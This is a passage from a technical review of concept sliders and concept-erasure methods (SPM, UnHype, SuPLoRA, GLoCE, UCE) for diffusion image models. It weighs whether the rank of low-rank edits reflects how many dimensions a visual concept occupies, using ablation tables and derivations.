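| Without the low-rank constraint | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Without the preserved attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The unconstrained version changed the picture more but aged the person less, so its side effects don't come simply from a stronger edit. The LoRA adapter probably has fewer side effects because it has fewer trainable parameters, which makes it less able to learn changes unrelated to age.

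The claim that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace" needs much more evidence than this. The version without preserved attributes was also low-rank, but it had the highest interference of the three. If low rank were enough to isolate age, that version should have changed race and gender little. The separation came largely from people listing the attributes to preserve.

The paper doesn't compare low ranks or state which one it used. The only rank given is in the instructions for the released code, copied on Ecosyste.ms and in a GitHub fork, where an example command trains an age slider at rank 4 with "male, female" as the preserved attributes. That command is for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, whereas the paper's main experiments use SDXL, so it doesn't show which rank was used for the results in the table.

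### The same control without a weight update

The formula for the noise prediction works without any adapter. In *FreeSliders*, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) run the frozen model three times at each denoising step, with the base, positive and negative prompts, and combine the three predictions. Like Gandikota and colleagues, they use only the base prompt for the first steps. This method can control age without changing the weights, so the rank of the weight update is zero and cannot be the dimension of age.

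They compared this with trained sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten concepts, 100 sliders for each and seven scales. The average LPIPS was 0.018 without training and 0.062 with it. They measured range as the change in CLIP similarity to the two opposite prompts from one end of the slider to the other. The range was 2.85 without training and 2.54 with it, a small difference compared with the spread of about 0.8 in both figures. Training a slider took 22 minutes, but generation with the trained slider took 6.5 seconds instead of 9.5.

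The target formula can produce a precise edit on its own, so the unconstrained version in the ablation probably lost its precision while training the weights to imitate the formula. If so, low rank limits the damage from training and doesn't reveal the size of the concept. The evidence is limited, because Ezra and colleagues don't measure changes of race or gender, and LPIPS is sensitive to how long the base prompt runs alone. Gandikota and colleagues had tried a related training-free baseline that adds guidance from "old person" to guidance from "picture of person". It did worse than their slider on age, with a CLIP change of 3.14, an LPIPS of 0.13 and an interference of 0.38. The *FreeSliders* formula also subtracts the opposite prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

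Ezra and colleagues also tried the nearest thing to a single direction in text space. They took the difference between the text embeddings of the positive and negative prompts and moved the base embedding along it. The range was only 0.93, compared with 2.85 when they took the same contrast between noise predictions. A fixed step in the embeddings doesn't seem to capture these attributes as well as a change that adapts to each image. But the embedding edits also changed the images very little (LPIPS 0.019), so the step may just have been too small.

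Other sliders put the learned change elsewhere. *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts* uses textual inversion to learn a new text embedding for the attribute, with no adapter in the image network. Its range was close to zero (0.08) in the benchmark by Ezra and colleagues, though they have a competing method. In *Text Slider*, Chiu, Fang and Chen look for low-rank directions in a pretrained component, so they don't have to retrain the slider for each diffusion model. If people can control an attribute from several places in the system, the attribute has no single rank of its own.

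### One knob, many directions

The scale $\alpha$ is a single number that multiplies a fixed update in every edited matrix at once, so a slider feels one-dimensional to use whatever the rank of the update. For example, one could fine-tune all the weights of Stable Diffusion, subtract the originals and multiply the difference by $\alpha$, which would then control a change to hundreds of millions of numbers. A slider with rank 4 in each of the 32 key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 would consist of 128 rank-one pieces, and $\alpha$ would scale them all together in fixed proportions.

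Age may plausibly have more than one dimension. People who look old may have wrinkles, grey hair or a stoop, but a user can also ask for a young woman with grey hair. An age slider changes these features together, in proportions set by its training prompts. Testing whether the update contains one direction or several would require scaling its parts separately and checking whether one greys the hair while another adds wrinkles.

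Gandikota and colleagues describe an even broader slider, for "repair", which they call a "single low-rank parameter direction". It reduces distorted bodies, unnatural placement of objects, inconsistent shapes and blur. In a comparison of 250 image pairs, raters found the repaired version more realistic 80.39% of the time. A narrower slider for hands cut the share of images with distorted hands from 62% to 22%. The repair slider controls several defects with one scale, but the training prompts grouped those defects together, so its success gives little reason to conclude that all image defects lie along one line.

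Not every attribute behaves like a line with two opposite directions. Gandikota and colleagues ran 15 sliders at 12 scales each. Attributes with a natural antonym, such as expensive and cheap, changed about equally in both directions, but for attributes that are hard to negate, such as wearing glasses, the effect stopped early on the negative side.

Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, found a sharper asymmetry when they trained adapters to switch lamps on and off in pictures of rooms. FLUX.1 Kontext edits an existing image according to an instruction. Instead of noise it predicts a velocity $v$, which is the direction in which to move the noisy latent. They had only about 320 pairs of images, about 90% of them synthetic, and they don't state the adapter's rank. They isolate the adapter's effect by running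 it at opposite scales on the same input:

$$\Delta=\frac{v(+s)-v(-s)}{2s}.$$

During training, each pair provides one task that turns the lamp on and another that turns it off. An extra loss, $\|\Delta_{\text{on}}+\Delta_{\text{off}}\|^2$, pushes the adapter's effects on the two tasks to be exact opposites. A single adapter, used with a positive scale for "on" and a negative scale for "off", turned lamps on about as well as before but was much worse at turning them off, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. The paper's explanation is that a lit lamp hides shadows and the true colours of surfaces, which the model has to reconstruct when the lamp goes off. The final method uses two adapters, the second trained with a different loss. The experiment shows that a simple on/off label needn't correspond to moving back and forth along one direction. It doesn't prove that switching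 a light off needs another dimension, because the change of loss could also explain the second adapter's success.

### Fifty sliders at once

Several sliders can run together, because their updates simply add:

$$W=W_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta W_i .$$

Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders on SDXL, some trained from prompts and others from image pairs, and report that image quality held up. If many of the updates had pushed the same outputs in the same direction, their effects would have accumulated and probably degraded the images. This suggests that the updates overlap only modestly, at least at the scales tested.

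Combining 50 sliders is weak evidence that the model has a separate, clean direction for each attribute. "Concept Sliders" shows the combined sliders as a series of pictures and doesn't measure whether the first attribute stays where the user set it when 49 others are added. Unrelated sliders could also coexist without such directions. Fifty rank-4 updates that shared nothing would take up 200 dimensions, while SDXL's text embeddings have 2,048, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles.

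Sliders can also share input directions without interfering with each other. For two rank-one updates $b_1a_1^\top$ and $b_2a_2^\top$, the overlap is $(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2)$, which is zero whenever the outputs $b_1$ and $b_2$ are orthogonal. Twenty sliders that all act on "person" might use the same $a$ to detect the word and twenty different vectors $b$ to change the picture. The fact that sliders compose is therefore weak evidence of how many text directions the attributes occupy. The direct test would be to calculate these overlaps from the trained updates for each weight matrix.

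### Splitting one concept into many directions

A slider starts with an attribute that somebody has already named. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start with a concept such as "monster" and look for the ways in which the model's monsters differ from one another. They generate about 5,000 images from one prompt with different random noise and convert each to a CLIP image embedding. They also do this for the final image that the model is heading towards at intermediate steps. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions in CLIP space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. For each direction $v_i$ they train one adapter with the loss

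$$1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,v_i),$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the adapter causes in the image's CLIP embedding.

By default, each adapter has rank one and there are 40 directions. The experiments used 32 directions to decompose individual concepts and 64 for artistic styles. For styles, ten of these directions matched the FID of 64 hand-specified Concept Sliders, measured against images made with the names of 4,388 artists. Adding directions improved the results up to about 40, after which the gains were small.

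*SliderSpace* also compares adapter ranks, which the original paper does not. With a fixed training budget, rank-one adapters gave better FID than higher-rank adapters. This suggests that many sliders don't need rank 4, though the fixed budget may have left the larger adapters undertrained. The loss also trains each adapter to produce movement along a single CLIP direction, which suits rank one. And FID measures the variety of the whole collection, not how completely any one adapter controls its attribute.

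Forty is a practical cutoff, not the dimension of any concept. PCA returns as many components as the space and the data allow. Their variance decreases steadily, but faster for some concepts than for others. The 50th component for "person" has about as much variance as the 20th for "waterfalls". The components are also directions in CLIP, which is a separate network from the diffusion model and arranges images in its own way.

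Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, make that last objection and look for directions inside the diffusion model's own text input. They generate 10,000 images from a prompt such as "A picture of a cat" and pick two of them, $i$ and $j$. They add noise to the first, let the model predict the clean latent $\hat z_0^{(i)}$, and ask how the embedding $e$ of the word "cat" would have to change to bring that prediction closer to the second. The answer is the gradient

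$$g=\nabla_e\big\|\hat z_0^{(i)}-z_0^{(j)}\big\|^2=2J^\top\big(\hat z_0^{(i)}-z_0^{(j)}\big),$$

where $J$ records how the prediction responds to small changes in the embedding. Multiplying by $J^\top$ discards any difference between the two cats that the word's embedding cannot influence. After collecting 10,000 gradients, they apply PCA and keep the components that explain more than $2.5/2048$ of the variance, or 2.5 times an equal share.

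To check that these directions matter, they moved the embedding along either a discovered direction or a random one of the same length. They made 2,000 image pairs per concept and measured the change with DreamSim, a learned metric for how different two images look.

| Concept | Components kept | Change, random direction | Change, discovered direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 95 | 0.085 | 0.249 |
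| Cat | 77 | 0.068 | 0.230 |
| Dog | 65 | 0.073 | 0.223 |
| Monster | 74 | 0.095 | 0.288 |
| Person | 68 | 0.091 | 0.261 |

Random directions had 30% to 35% of the effect of the discovered directions, so the model's sensitivity is clearly uneven, but it isn't confined to one direction. Part of the random directions' effect may come from their overlap with the discovered subspace. In 2,048 dimensions, about 3% to 5% of a random direction's squared length falls inside a subspace of 65 to 95 dimensions, which corresponds to 18% to 22% of its length. Another part may come from sensitive directions that the method missed. Removing the overlap before testing would separate the two effects.

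Skierś and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of concepts in a toy model trained on squares that varied in three attributes, triangles that varied in four and circles that varied in six. Their estimates were three, four and eight dimensions. The two extra directions for the circle changed the picture six to nine times as much as random directions outside the recovered subspace, so they weren't just estimation noise. The model had become sensitive to directions that the data didn't require. Even a perfect count of a concept's attributes in the world could therefore give the wrong number of dimensions for the model.

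The counts for real concepts are less reliable than this test might suggest. In the toy model, a specialised autoencoder estimated the number of dimensions, whereas the figures of 65 to 95 come from a PCA cut-off and would change with a different one. When Skierś and colleagues instead decomposed the gradients with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each gradient as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, they found between 1,425 and 1,880 active features per concept. For "monster", the number rose from 1,497 to 9,228 as they enlarged the dictionary. These features needn't be independent, so they aren't dimensions, but the results show how much a count of "directions" depends on the tool.

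These findings are compatible with a rank-one eraser. Both *SliderSpace* and *ELROND* compare pictures of monsters with other pictures of monsters, so they would barely detect a component that all monsters share and that distinguishes them from teapots. A rank-one eraser could remove every monster by blocking only that component, even though the model can vary its monsters in dozens of ways.

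## Erasing a concept with adapters of rank one and higher

Lyu and colleagues trained erasers that act along a single direction in each layer, then repeated the training with two, four and eight directions. The extra directions made almost no difference. Results also changed little with the eraser's rank in two later papers. A one-dimensional concept would produce this pattern, but other features of each experiment could produce it for a concept with many dimensions.

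### How SPM works

Lyu and colleagues call their method SPM, for "semi-permeable membrane", because it should let every concept through except the target. In each adapted layer it adds one term to the original output:

$$y=Wx+(v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\,v_{\text{sig}} .$$

For an input $x$, the adapter adds the vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ scaled by $v_{\text{reg}}^\top x$. This is a rank-one update $ba^\top$ with $a=v_{\text{reg}}$ and $b=v_{\text{sig}}$. Training starts with $v_{\text{sig}}$ at zero and keeps the original weights frozen.

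The adapters go into the linear and convolution layers throughout the U-Net, not only into the key and value matrices. Lyu and colleagues don't say how many layers have adapters, but they report that an eraser adds about 0.05% to the model's size. The U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million parameters, so one eraser has roughly 430,000. That is enough for about 200 rank-one adapters on 768-to-1280 matrices, or perhaps half as many if the adapters for convolutions are larger. Either way, the total rank is several times that of a rank-one edit to every $W_k$ and $W_v$, which is 32. Most of these layers also take image features as input, so an adapter can respond to a half-formed cartoon mouse in the latent as well as to the word "Mickey".

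To erase a target prompt $c$, training pushes the adapted model's noise prediction for $c$ towards

$$\epsilon_\theta(c_a)-\eta\big(\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c_a)\big),$$

where $c_a$ is the anchor and all the predictions in the formula come from the frozen model. The anchor is the empty prompt in nearly all of their experiments, so the bracket is the same contribution of the prompt that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. With $\eta=0$, the word "Mickey" would simply stop affecting the picture. With the default, $\eta=1$, it pushes the picture away from Mickey as strongly as it used to pull towards him.

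A second loss, latent anchoring, protects everything else. At each training step it samples other text embeddings $c'$ and penalises any change in the model's prediction for them. The chance of picking an embedding is proportional to

$$\big(1-|\cos(c',c)|\big)^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha=1$ by default. An embedding whose cosine with the target is 0.2 is therefore four times as likely to come up as one whose cosine is 0.8. Near-synonyms of the target can change with it, while distant concepts mostly have to stay where they are.

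The last component is a gate, which Lyu and colleagues call facilitated transport. When a user enters a prompt $p$, the gate multiplies the adapter's output by

$$\gamma(p)=\max\big(s_f,\,s_t\big).$$

Here $s_f$ is the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target's name, and $s_t$ is the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. For "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, but the whole name appears, so the adapter for Van Gogh runs at full strength. A prompt for Picasso gets a weaker edit because it doesn't contain Van Gogh's name. The adapter for Snoopy is also weaker on a prompt such as "a cartoon beagle asleep on a red doghouse", which describes Snoopy without naming him. The gate therefore protects other concepts partly by weakening the edit on prompts that omit the target's name, even when they describe the target.

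### Erasing Mickey at four ranks

For the rank sweep, Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They scored erasure with the CLIP score and what they call the CLIP error rate, the share of pictures that CLIP matches to the anchor instead of to "Mickey". A successful edit raises the error rate. Their protocol is to put each name into 80 prompt templates and generate ten images from each. For characters they didn't erase, they computed the FID between the edited and the original model's pictures, so a higher FID means more unintended change to those characters. The last three rows of the table come from a separate test in which they switched off anchoring, the gate, or both at rank one.

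| Adapter | CLIP score, Mickey | Error rate, Mickey (%) | FID, Snoopy | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 71.94 | 2.50 | – | – |
| Rank 1 | 63.04 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 7.40 |
| Rank 2 | 61.96 | 15.25 | 32.08 | 8.43 |
| Rank 4 | 62.70 | 14.88 | 31.21 | 7.53 |
| Rank 8 | 62.01 | 16.62 | 32.04 | 7.96 |
| Rank 1, no gate | 53.67 | 35.12 | 50.33 | 16.52 |
| Rank 1, no anchoring | 54.06 | 41.12 | 42.25 | 17.69 |
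| Rank 1, neither | 45.68 | 78.88 | 103.50 | 37.80 |

Going from rank one to rank eight raised the error rate by 3.1 percentage points and Snoopy's FID by 0.8. Removing both safeguards at rank one raised the error rate by 65.4 points and the FID by 72.2. In this experiment, regularisation had far more influence than rank on both erasure and damage. A single direction per layer can produce a much stronger edit than any in the sweep, so a shortage of directions did not limit erasure there.

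The small differences between the ranks don't look like an effect of rank. Ranks 2 and 8 gave lower CLIP scores for Mickey and higher FIDs for Snoopy than ranks 1 and 4 did. If a concept had two dimensions, rank 4 should not give results like those of rank 1. It looks more like the four runs happened to produce slightly stronger or weaker edits. The 3.1-point difference in error rates would have a standard error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone, even if the 800 pictures for each rank were independent.

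The strength $\eta$ had a larger effect than rank in a similar test on Snoopy, also with rank-one adapters. Raising $\eta$ from 0.5 to 10 increased Snoopy's error rate from 18.13% to 41.38%, while Mickey's FID rose only from 27.06 to 29.80. Raising $\eta$ is therefore a much easier way to get a more thorough erasure from SPM than adding directions.

The error rate is a doubtful measure of whether Mickey is gone. At every rank, CLIP matched more than 83% of the pictures to "Mickey" rather than the anchor. Lyu and colleagues argue from sample images that the full version already removes him, and that versions without the safeguards score lower because they change other things, such as the background. If they are right, the component test exaggerates the difference in erasure, although the damage to Snoopy and dogs is still large.

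By its formula, the gate is fully open for any prompt that contains the whole name "Mickey", so switching it on shouldn't change those pictures. Yet with anchoring, the gate lowered the error rate from 35.12% to 13.50%, and Lyu and colleagues don't explain why. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together in another experiment, Mickey's error rate was 39.50%, nearly three times the rate for the rank-one eraser in the sweep. The error rate at a fixed rank evidently depends heavily on the set-up, and the paper may not report every difference between these set-ups.

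The gate also makes the sweep a poor test of how rank affects collateral damage. It was on at every rank, and it weakens the adapter on prompts for Snoopy regardless of how the adapter would otherwise have affected those images. A sweep without the gate would show whether higher-rank adapters separate Mickey from Snoopy any better.

### One rank for a painting and for nudity

Lyu and colleagues used rank-one adapters to erase concepts of very different breadth. After erasing a single painting, *The Starry Night*, they compared the edited model's pictures with the original model's using a copy-detection score, which is higher when two pictures are more alike. The score was 0.09 for *The Starry Night* and 0.87 for another Van Gogh, *Café Terrace at Night*. Other rank-one adapters erased cartoon characters and Van Gogh's entire style, and one for nudity reduced detections of exposed body parts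 by 85.3%.

Lyu and colleagues used the same rank to erase one painting, one painter's style and nudity in general. These concepts are unlikely to have the same dimension, so the rank of an edit probably doesn't match the dimension of its target. Nudity needed a stronger edit, but instead of raising the rank, they trained for 15,000 steps rather than 3,000, raised $\eta$ from 1 to 3, cut the weight on anchoring from 1,000 to 100 and doubled the gate's output. They also recommend doubling the gate's output for artistic styles.

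A rank-one eraser can also leave recognisable parts of its target. When Lyu and colleagues moved their eraser for "cat" to fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, cats that looked partly human often became people with cat ears. They suggest that the models associate cat ears with people more than with cats, since the prompt "cat ears" produced people wearing them. The eraser removed the features the pictures shared with the models' ordinary cats but left the ears, which most people would still count as part of a cat.

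Mickey may also be an easy case. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that each erased ten kinds of object at once, and reports how often a classifier still recognised the erased object in the pictures. With SPM, it recognised cassette players in 0% of pictures, chainsaws in 32% and golf balls in 100%. All the adapters ran together, so these results don't show how well a single adapter for golf balls would work, but they are a reason not to generalise from Mickey alone.

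### A new adapter for every prompt

UnHype, a method from Wójcik and colleagues, trains a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) instead of storing a fixed adapter. The hypernetwork takes the CLIP embedding of the prompt and returns a LoRA adapter for the cross-attention layers. For a target such as "golf ball", the adapter should redirect the image to an anchor such as "a sports ball", and for an unrelated prompt its weights should be close to zero.

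Training such a network directly would require a finished adapter for every target. Wójcik and colleagues avoid this by teaching the hypernetwork to imitate the training process itself. Its second input is a step number $s$, and the difference between its outputs at consecutive steps has to match one step of gradient descent on an erasing loss:

$$H(c,s+1)-H(c,s)\;\approx\;-\mu\,\nabla_{\theta_s}\mathcal L_{\text{erase}}\,,\qquad \theta_s=H(c,s).$$

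Here $\mu$ is a learning rate, and the erasing loss has the same form as SPM's. After training, the hypernetwork produces the adapter for the last step in one pass.

Wójcik and colleagues varied the rank of the generated adapters while erasing the ten classes of Imagenette, a small dataset of photographs of easily distinguished objects. The table shows the share of pictures that a ResNet-50 classifier still recognised as the erased class, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions from the MS-COCO dataset. The averages without tench, a freshwater fish, are calculated from the per-class figures.

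| Rank | All ten classes (%) | Tench (%) | The other nine (%) | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 4.9 | 30.61 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 5.2 | 30.62 |
| 6 | 5 | 26 | 3.2 | 30.62 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 | 30.62 |
| 12 | 5 | 22 | 3.4 | 30.61 |

Erasure was strong at every rank. Rank 9 did best overall, but only because of the tench, and rank 6 did best on the other nine classes. Recognition of the tench went up, down and up again as the rank increased, as one would expect if the training runs differed by chance. On the other nine classes, ranks 6 and above did one or two percentage points better than ranks 1 and 3, and only repeated runs could show whether that difference is real.

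The balance between the two training losses also affected the result. The rank sweep seems to have given the erasing loss 20 times the weight of the loss that protects other concepts, because its row for rank 6 is identical, class by class, to a row in a different test that used that ratio. With equal weights, average recognition fell to 3%, lower than at any rank in the sweep. Rank 9 was best only at the sweep's ratio, and Wójcik and colleagues used rank 6 and a different ratio for their main Imagenette result.

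This sweep differs from the control experiment of erasing ten unrelated objects as a single target, because the hypernetwork gives each prompt its own rank-one update. The updates for a church and a golf ball can use different directions in every matrix, so the sweep does not show that one direction is enough for all ten objects. It also does not isolate the dimension of a single object, because the hypernetwork does most of the recognising, and it is a nonlinear network in which only the individual layers have ranks.

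The constant CLIP score is also weak evidence that rank has no effect on damage. For ordinary captions the hypernetwork should return almost no edit, so the score would hardly change at any rank. Wójcik and colleagues found damage that this score doesn't detect. When they used the empty prompt as the anchor instead of a related object, pictures of things similar to the target matched their prompts worse. In another experiment, at rank 9, they erased golden and Labrador retrievers while trying to preserve other dogs. Recognition of the Chesapeake Bay retriever fell from 93.3% to 16.0%, although the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.60, almost the same as in the rank sweep.

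### Directions that protect a broader category

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* contains the remaining sweep. Its method, SuPLoRA, erases related concepts in groups. For example, 30 celebrities share one adapter, which is meant to remove them all without damaging their supertype, "person". The training loss lowers attention to the celebrities' tokens in the regions where a segmentation program finds the celebrities, and an ordinary denoising loss covers the rest of the picture.

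In the update $\Delta W=BA$, the matrix $A$ picks out input directions and $B$ maps them to changes in the output. (The SuPLoRA paper swaps the letters.) SuPLoRA fixes $A$ before training and trains only $B$. To choose $A$, it uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of embeddings of supertype descriptions, then selects input directions orthogonal to them. If an embedding $h$ lies in the span of those main directions, then $Ah=0$, so $\Delta W h=BAh=0$ and the adapter cannot change the layer's output for $h$, whatever values $B$ takes in training.

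| Directions in $A$ | Erased concepts still recognised (%) | CLIP score, supertype | Share of information kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.78 | 25.43 | 89.79 |
| 3 | 5.72 | 26.10 | 98.01 |
| 5 | 5.83 | 26.21 | 98.53 |
| 7 | 6.67 | 26.18 | 98.75 |
| 9 | 6.66 | 26.20 | 98.85 |

The last column shows how well a few directions approximate a matrix that SuPLoRA builds to avoid the supertype. A share of 98% at three directions therefore relates to the protection of "person", not to the number of dimensions in the erased concepts, such as Adam Driver or Amy Adams.

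It is less clear why protection improves with more directions. If every direction in $A$ is at right angles to the supertype, one direction should protect it as well as five. The paper's explanation is that one direction cannot span the space outside the supertype. Another possibility is that a single direction requires larger changes in $B$, which then affect prompts about people whose embeddings aren't exactly within the protected directions.

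The number of directions in $A$ also caps the rank of $\Delta W$, so the column on erased concepts compares adapters of different ranks, and its values barely change. Each adapter with one direction per matrix had to handle its whole group, including the group of 30 celebrities. The names and faces of 30 people are unlikely to occupy a single dimension. The near-constant results are much easier to explain if the adapter only needs to detect that a prompt concerns one of these people and then disrupt the attention to that person. However, SuPLoRA merges the adapters of all the groups into one matrix, so the finished update can have a higher rank than each adapter.

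An ablation in the same paper gives stronger evidence against treating the adapter's input directions as those of the concept. It compared ordinary LoRA, LoRA with a frozen random $A$, and SuPLoRA.

| Version | Erased celebrities / objects still recognised (%) | Preserved celebrities / objects recognised (%) | CLIP score, supertype |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ both trained | 4.16 / 2.41 | 79.12 / 56.50 | 25.19 |
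| Random $A$, frozen | 5.42 / 2.16 | 81.12 / 59.87 | 26.08 |
| SuPLoRA's $A$, frozen | 5.41 / 2.08 | 83.38 / 61.50 | 26.21 |

Erasure worked about as well with random input directions as with trained ones. In a space of 768 dimensions, nearly every embedding has a small component along any random direction, and training can make $B$ large enough to exploit it. The random directions were unrelated to the celebrities, so the edit's success cannot show where the model represents them. Freezing a random $A$ also gave 0.89 of the 1.02 improvement in the supertype's score, and choosing the directions carefully added the rest. The paper suggests that freezing the matrix helps because it leaves training less freedom to interfere with other concepts. Low rank may have helped the age slider in the same way.

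### Gates that depend on the picture

*Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) uses low rank differently. Its method, GLoCE, edits only the part of a picture where the target appears. If the target is a celebrity and the prompt asks for them standing in a kitchen, the kitchen should stay as it was.

GLoCE generates a few images and calculates its low-rank matrices from them, without any training. Lee and colleagues first remove the principal components of the target's embeddings, then map what is left into a low-rank subspace of a different but related concept. A gate controls where this happens. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), both the gate and the adapter act on image embeddings, and the gate opens only for target concepts. SPM's gate instead produces one number per prompt,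 which applies to the whole image.

The number of principal components that GLoCE removes is more closely related to concept dimension than the rank of a trained adapter is, because the directions come from the target's own embeddings. The gate also handles detection, so the low-rank matrices don't have to separate the target from everything else. If erasure improved up to three removed components and then leveled off, that would be fairly good evidence that three directions matter for this concept at that layer, though the gate might still have missed some regions containing the target. Because the gate depends on the input, the edit is nonlinear, so no single matrix $\Delta W$ describes the whole eraser, and the rank of the low-rank matrices isn't the rank of the edit.

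### Comparing the sweeps

All three rank sweeps used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table gives the full range of each result across the ranks tried.

| Method | Model | Target | Ranks | Erasure | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Mickey | 1, 2, 4, 8 | CLIP error rate 13.5–16.6%, highest at rank 8 | Snoopy's FID 31.2–32.1, no trend |
| UnHype | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ten Imagenette classes | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 | Still recognised 4–8%, lowest at rank 9 | CLIP score on ordinary captions 30.61–30.62 |
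| SuPLoRA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Groups of celebrities, objects and nudity terms | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Still recognised 5.7–6.7%, slightly higher at ranks 7 and 9 | Supertype's CLIP score 25.43 at rank 1, about 26.2 from rank 5 |

Results can't be compared between rows because the measures and targets differ. Within each row, the results vary little compared with the effect of the erasure itself. The only clear gain from extra directions is in SuPLoRA's protection of the supertype.

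These findings may not carry over to newer models. Wójcik and colleagues used rank 1 to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and rank 4 to erase it from FLUX. They did not compare ranks for nudity on either model, so the difference does not show that FLUX needs a higher rank. They also changed the learning rate, the list of target words and the layers that received adapters, using the value projections and output transformations on FLUX instead of the cross-attention layers. Ziv and Sharif cite EraseAnything, an eraser designed for newer models, as evidence that applying these methods to those models takes extra care.

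Learning rate is a problem for the sweeps on trained adapters, because a higher rank makes the weights change faster at the same setting. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix $W$. When $B$ starts at zero, the first step of gradient descent with learning rate $\mu$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\mu\,G A^\top A ,$$

compared with $-\mu G$ if one trained the full matrix. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* derives this relation for its frozen $A$, where it holds at every step. If the $r$ rows of $A$ are random vectors of similar length, $A^\top A$ is on average $r$ times as large as it would be with one row. The first step at rank eight is then about eight times as large as at rank one.

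SPM uses an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales gradients, so the factor of eight does not apply exactly. But the effect of the first step still grows with the number of rows unless the adapter's scale compensates. Dividing the update by $r$, as Hu and colleagues did for language models, roughly cancels this growth with Adam. Lyu and colleagues list one learning rate and one default schedule of 3,000 steps, and mention no adjustment for rank. The slightly higher error rate at rank eight could therefore come from faster training.

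Too little training could produce the opposite bias. A larger adapter may need more steps before it uses its extra directions, so a sweep with a fixed schedule would show no benefit from them. In UnHype, the hypernetwork outputs every number in the adapter, so its last layer grows with the rank, and the sweep varies the size of the hypernetwork as well as the rank of the edit.

The tables give only one result for each rank, so chance differences between training runs are hard to rule out. Lyu and colleagues generated all their pictures from one fixed random seed, which makes comparisons between pictures fairer but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. SuPLoRA's tests used eight pictures for each of the 60 erased celebrities and objects, so its rise from 5.83% at rank five to 6.67% at rank seven amounts to about four pictures out of 480.

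## Closed-form edits, whose rank is set by the number of embeddings edited

The experimenter chooses the rank of a trained adapter, but the rank of a closed-form edit depends on how many text embeddings the experimenter edits. Editing one embedding gives an update of rank one in each matrix, whatever the target is.

### Deriving the update

For Unified Concept Editing (UCE), Gandikota and colleagues draw up two lists of text embeddings. $E$ contains the embeddings to edit, each with a desired output $v_i^*$, and $P$ contains the embeddings to preserve. To erase a concept, they set $v_i^*$ to the output that the original matrix $W$ gives for an anchor $c_i^*$, so that $v_i^*=Wc_i^*$. The edited matrix $W+\Delta W$ should then minimise

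$$\sum_{i\in E}\|(W+\Delta W)c_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|\Delta W\,c_j\|^2 .$$

The first sum measures how far the edited embeddings are from their new outputs, and the second how far the preserved ones have moved. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta W$ to zero gives

$$\Delta W\,M=\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-Wc_i)\,c_i^\top,\qquad M=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top ,$$

and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives the update:

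$$\Delta W=\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-Wc_i)\,c_i^\top M^{-1}.$$

Each term in the sum has rank one, so the rank of $\Delta W$ is at most the number of edited embeddings. The preserved embeddings appear only in $M$, so they change the input directions the update acts on but can't raise its rank, however many there are. Gandikota and colleagues also erase up to 1,000 artists at once. At 1,000, the bound exceeds the largest rank the matrix can have, so it no longer restricts the update.

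The inverse of $M$ exists only if the two lists together span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues add an artificial preserved vector along each coordinate axis. Giving these vectors weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda I$ to $M$, which is equivalent to adding the penalty $\lambda\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ to the objective. This penalty discourages changes to the weight matrix equally in all directions.

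UCE's ancestor, TIME (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023), protects other concepts with this general penalty alone. Its purpose was to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. Given the source "a pack of roses" and the destination "a pack of blue roses", it makes the model draw blue roses by default. When TIME edits one embedding $c$, the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta W=\frac{(v^*-Wc)\,c^\top}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}.$$

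The update's input direction is the target's embedding $c$, so the output for every other embedding changes in proportion to its inner product with $c$. An edit that makes doctors female may therefore make teachers female too. Gandikota and colleagues use this example to show why a general penalty isn't enough. If "teacher" is on the preserved list, $M^{-1}$ turns the input direction away from the embedding of "teacher".

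The update's output direction is the difference between the matrix's outputs for the anchor and for the target's name, and its input direction depends on the preserved list. Neither direction comes from searching for the concept inside the model, and a different anchor or list gives a different rank-one update for the same concept.

### One change to the text, repeated in every matrix

The desired output is $Wc^*$, so for a single target the edited matrix factorises:

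$$W+\Delta W=W\big(I+(c^*-c)\,a^\top\big),\qquad a=M^{-1}c .$$

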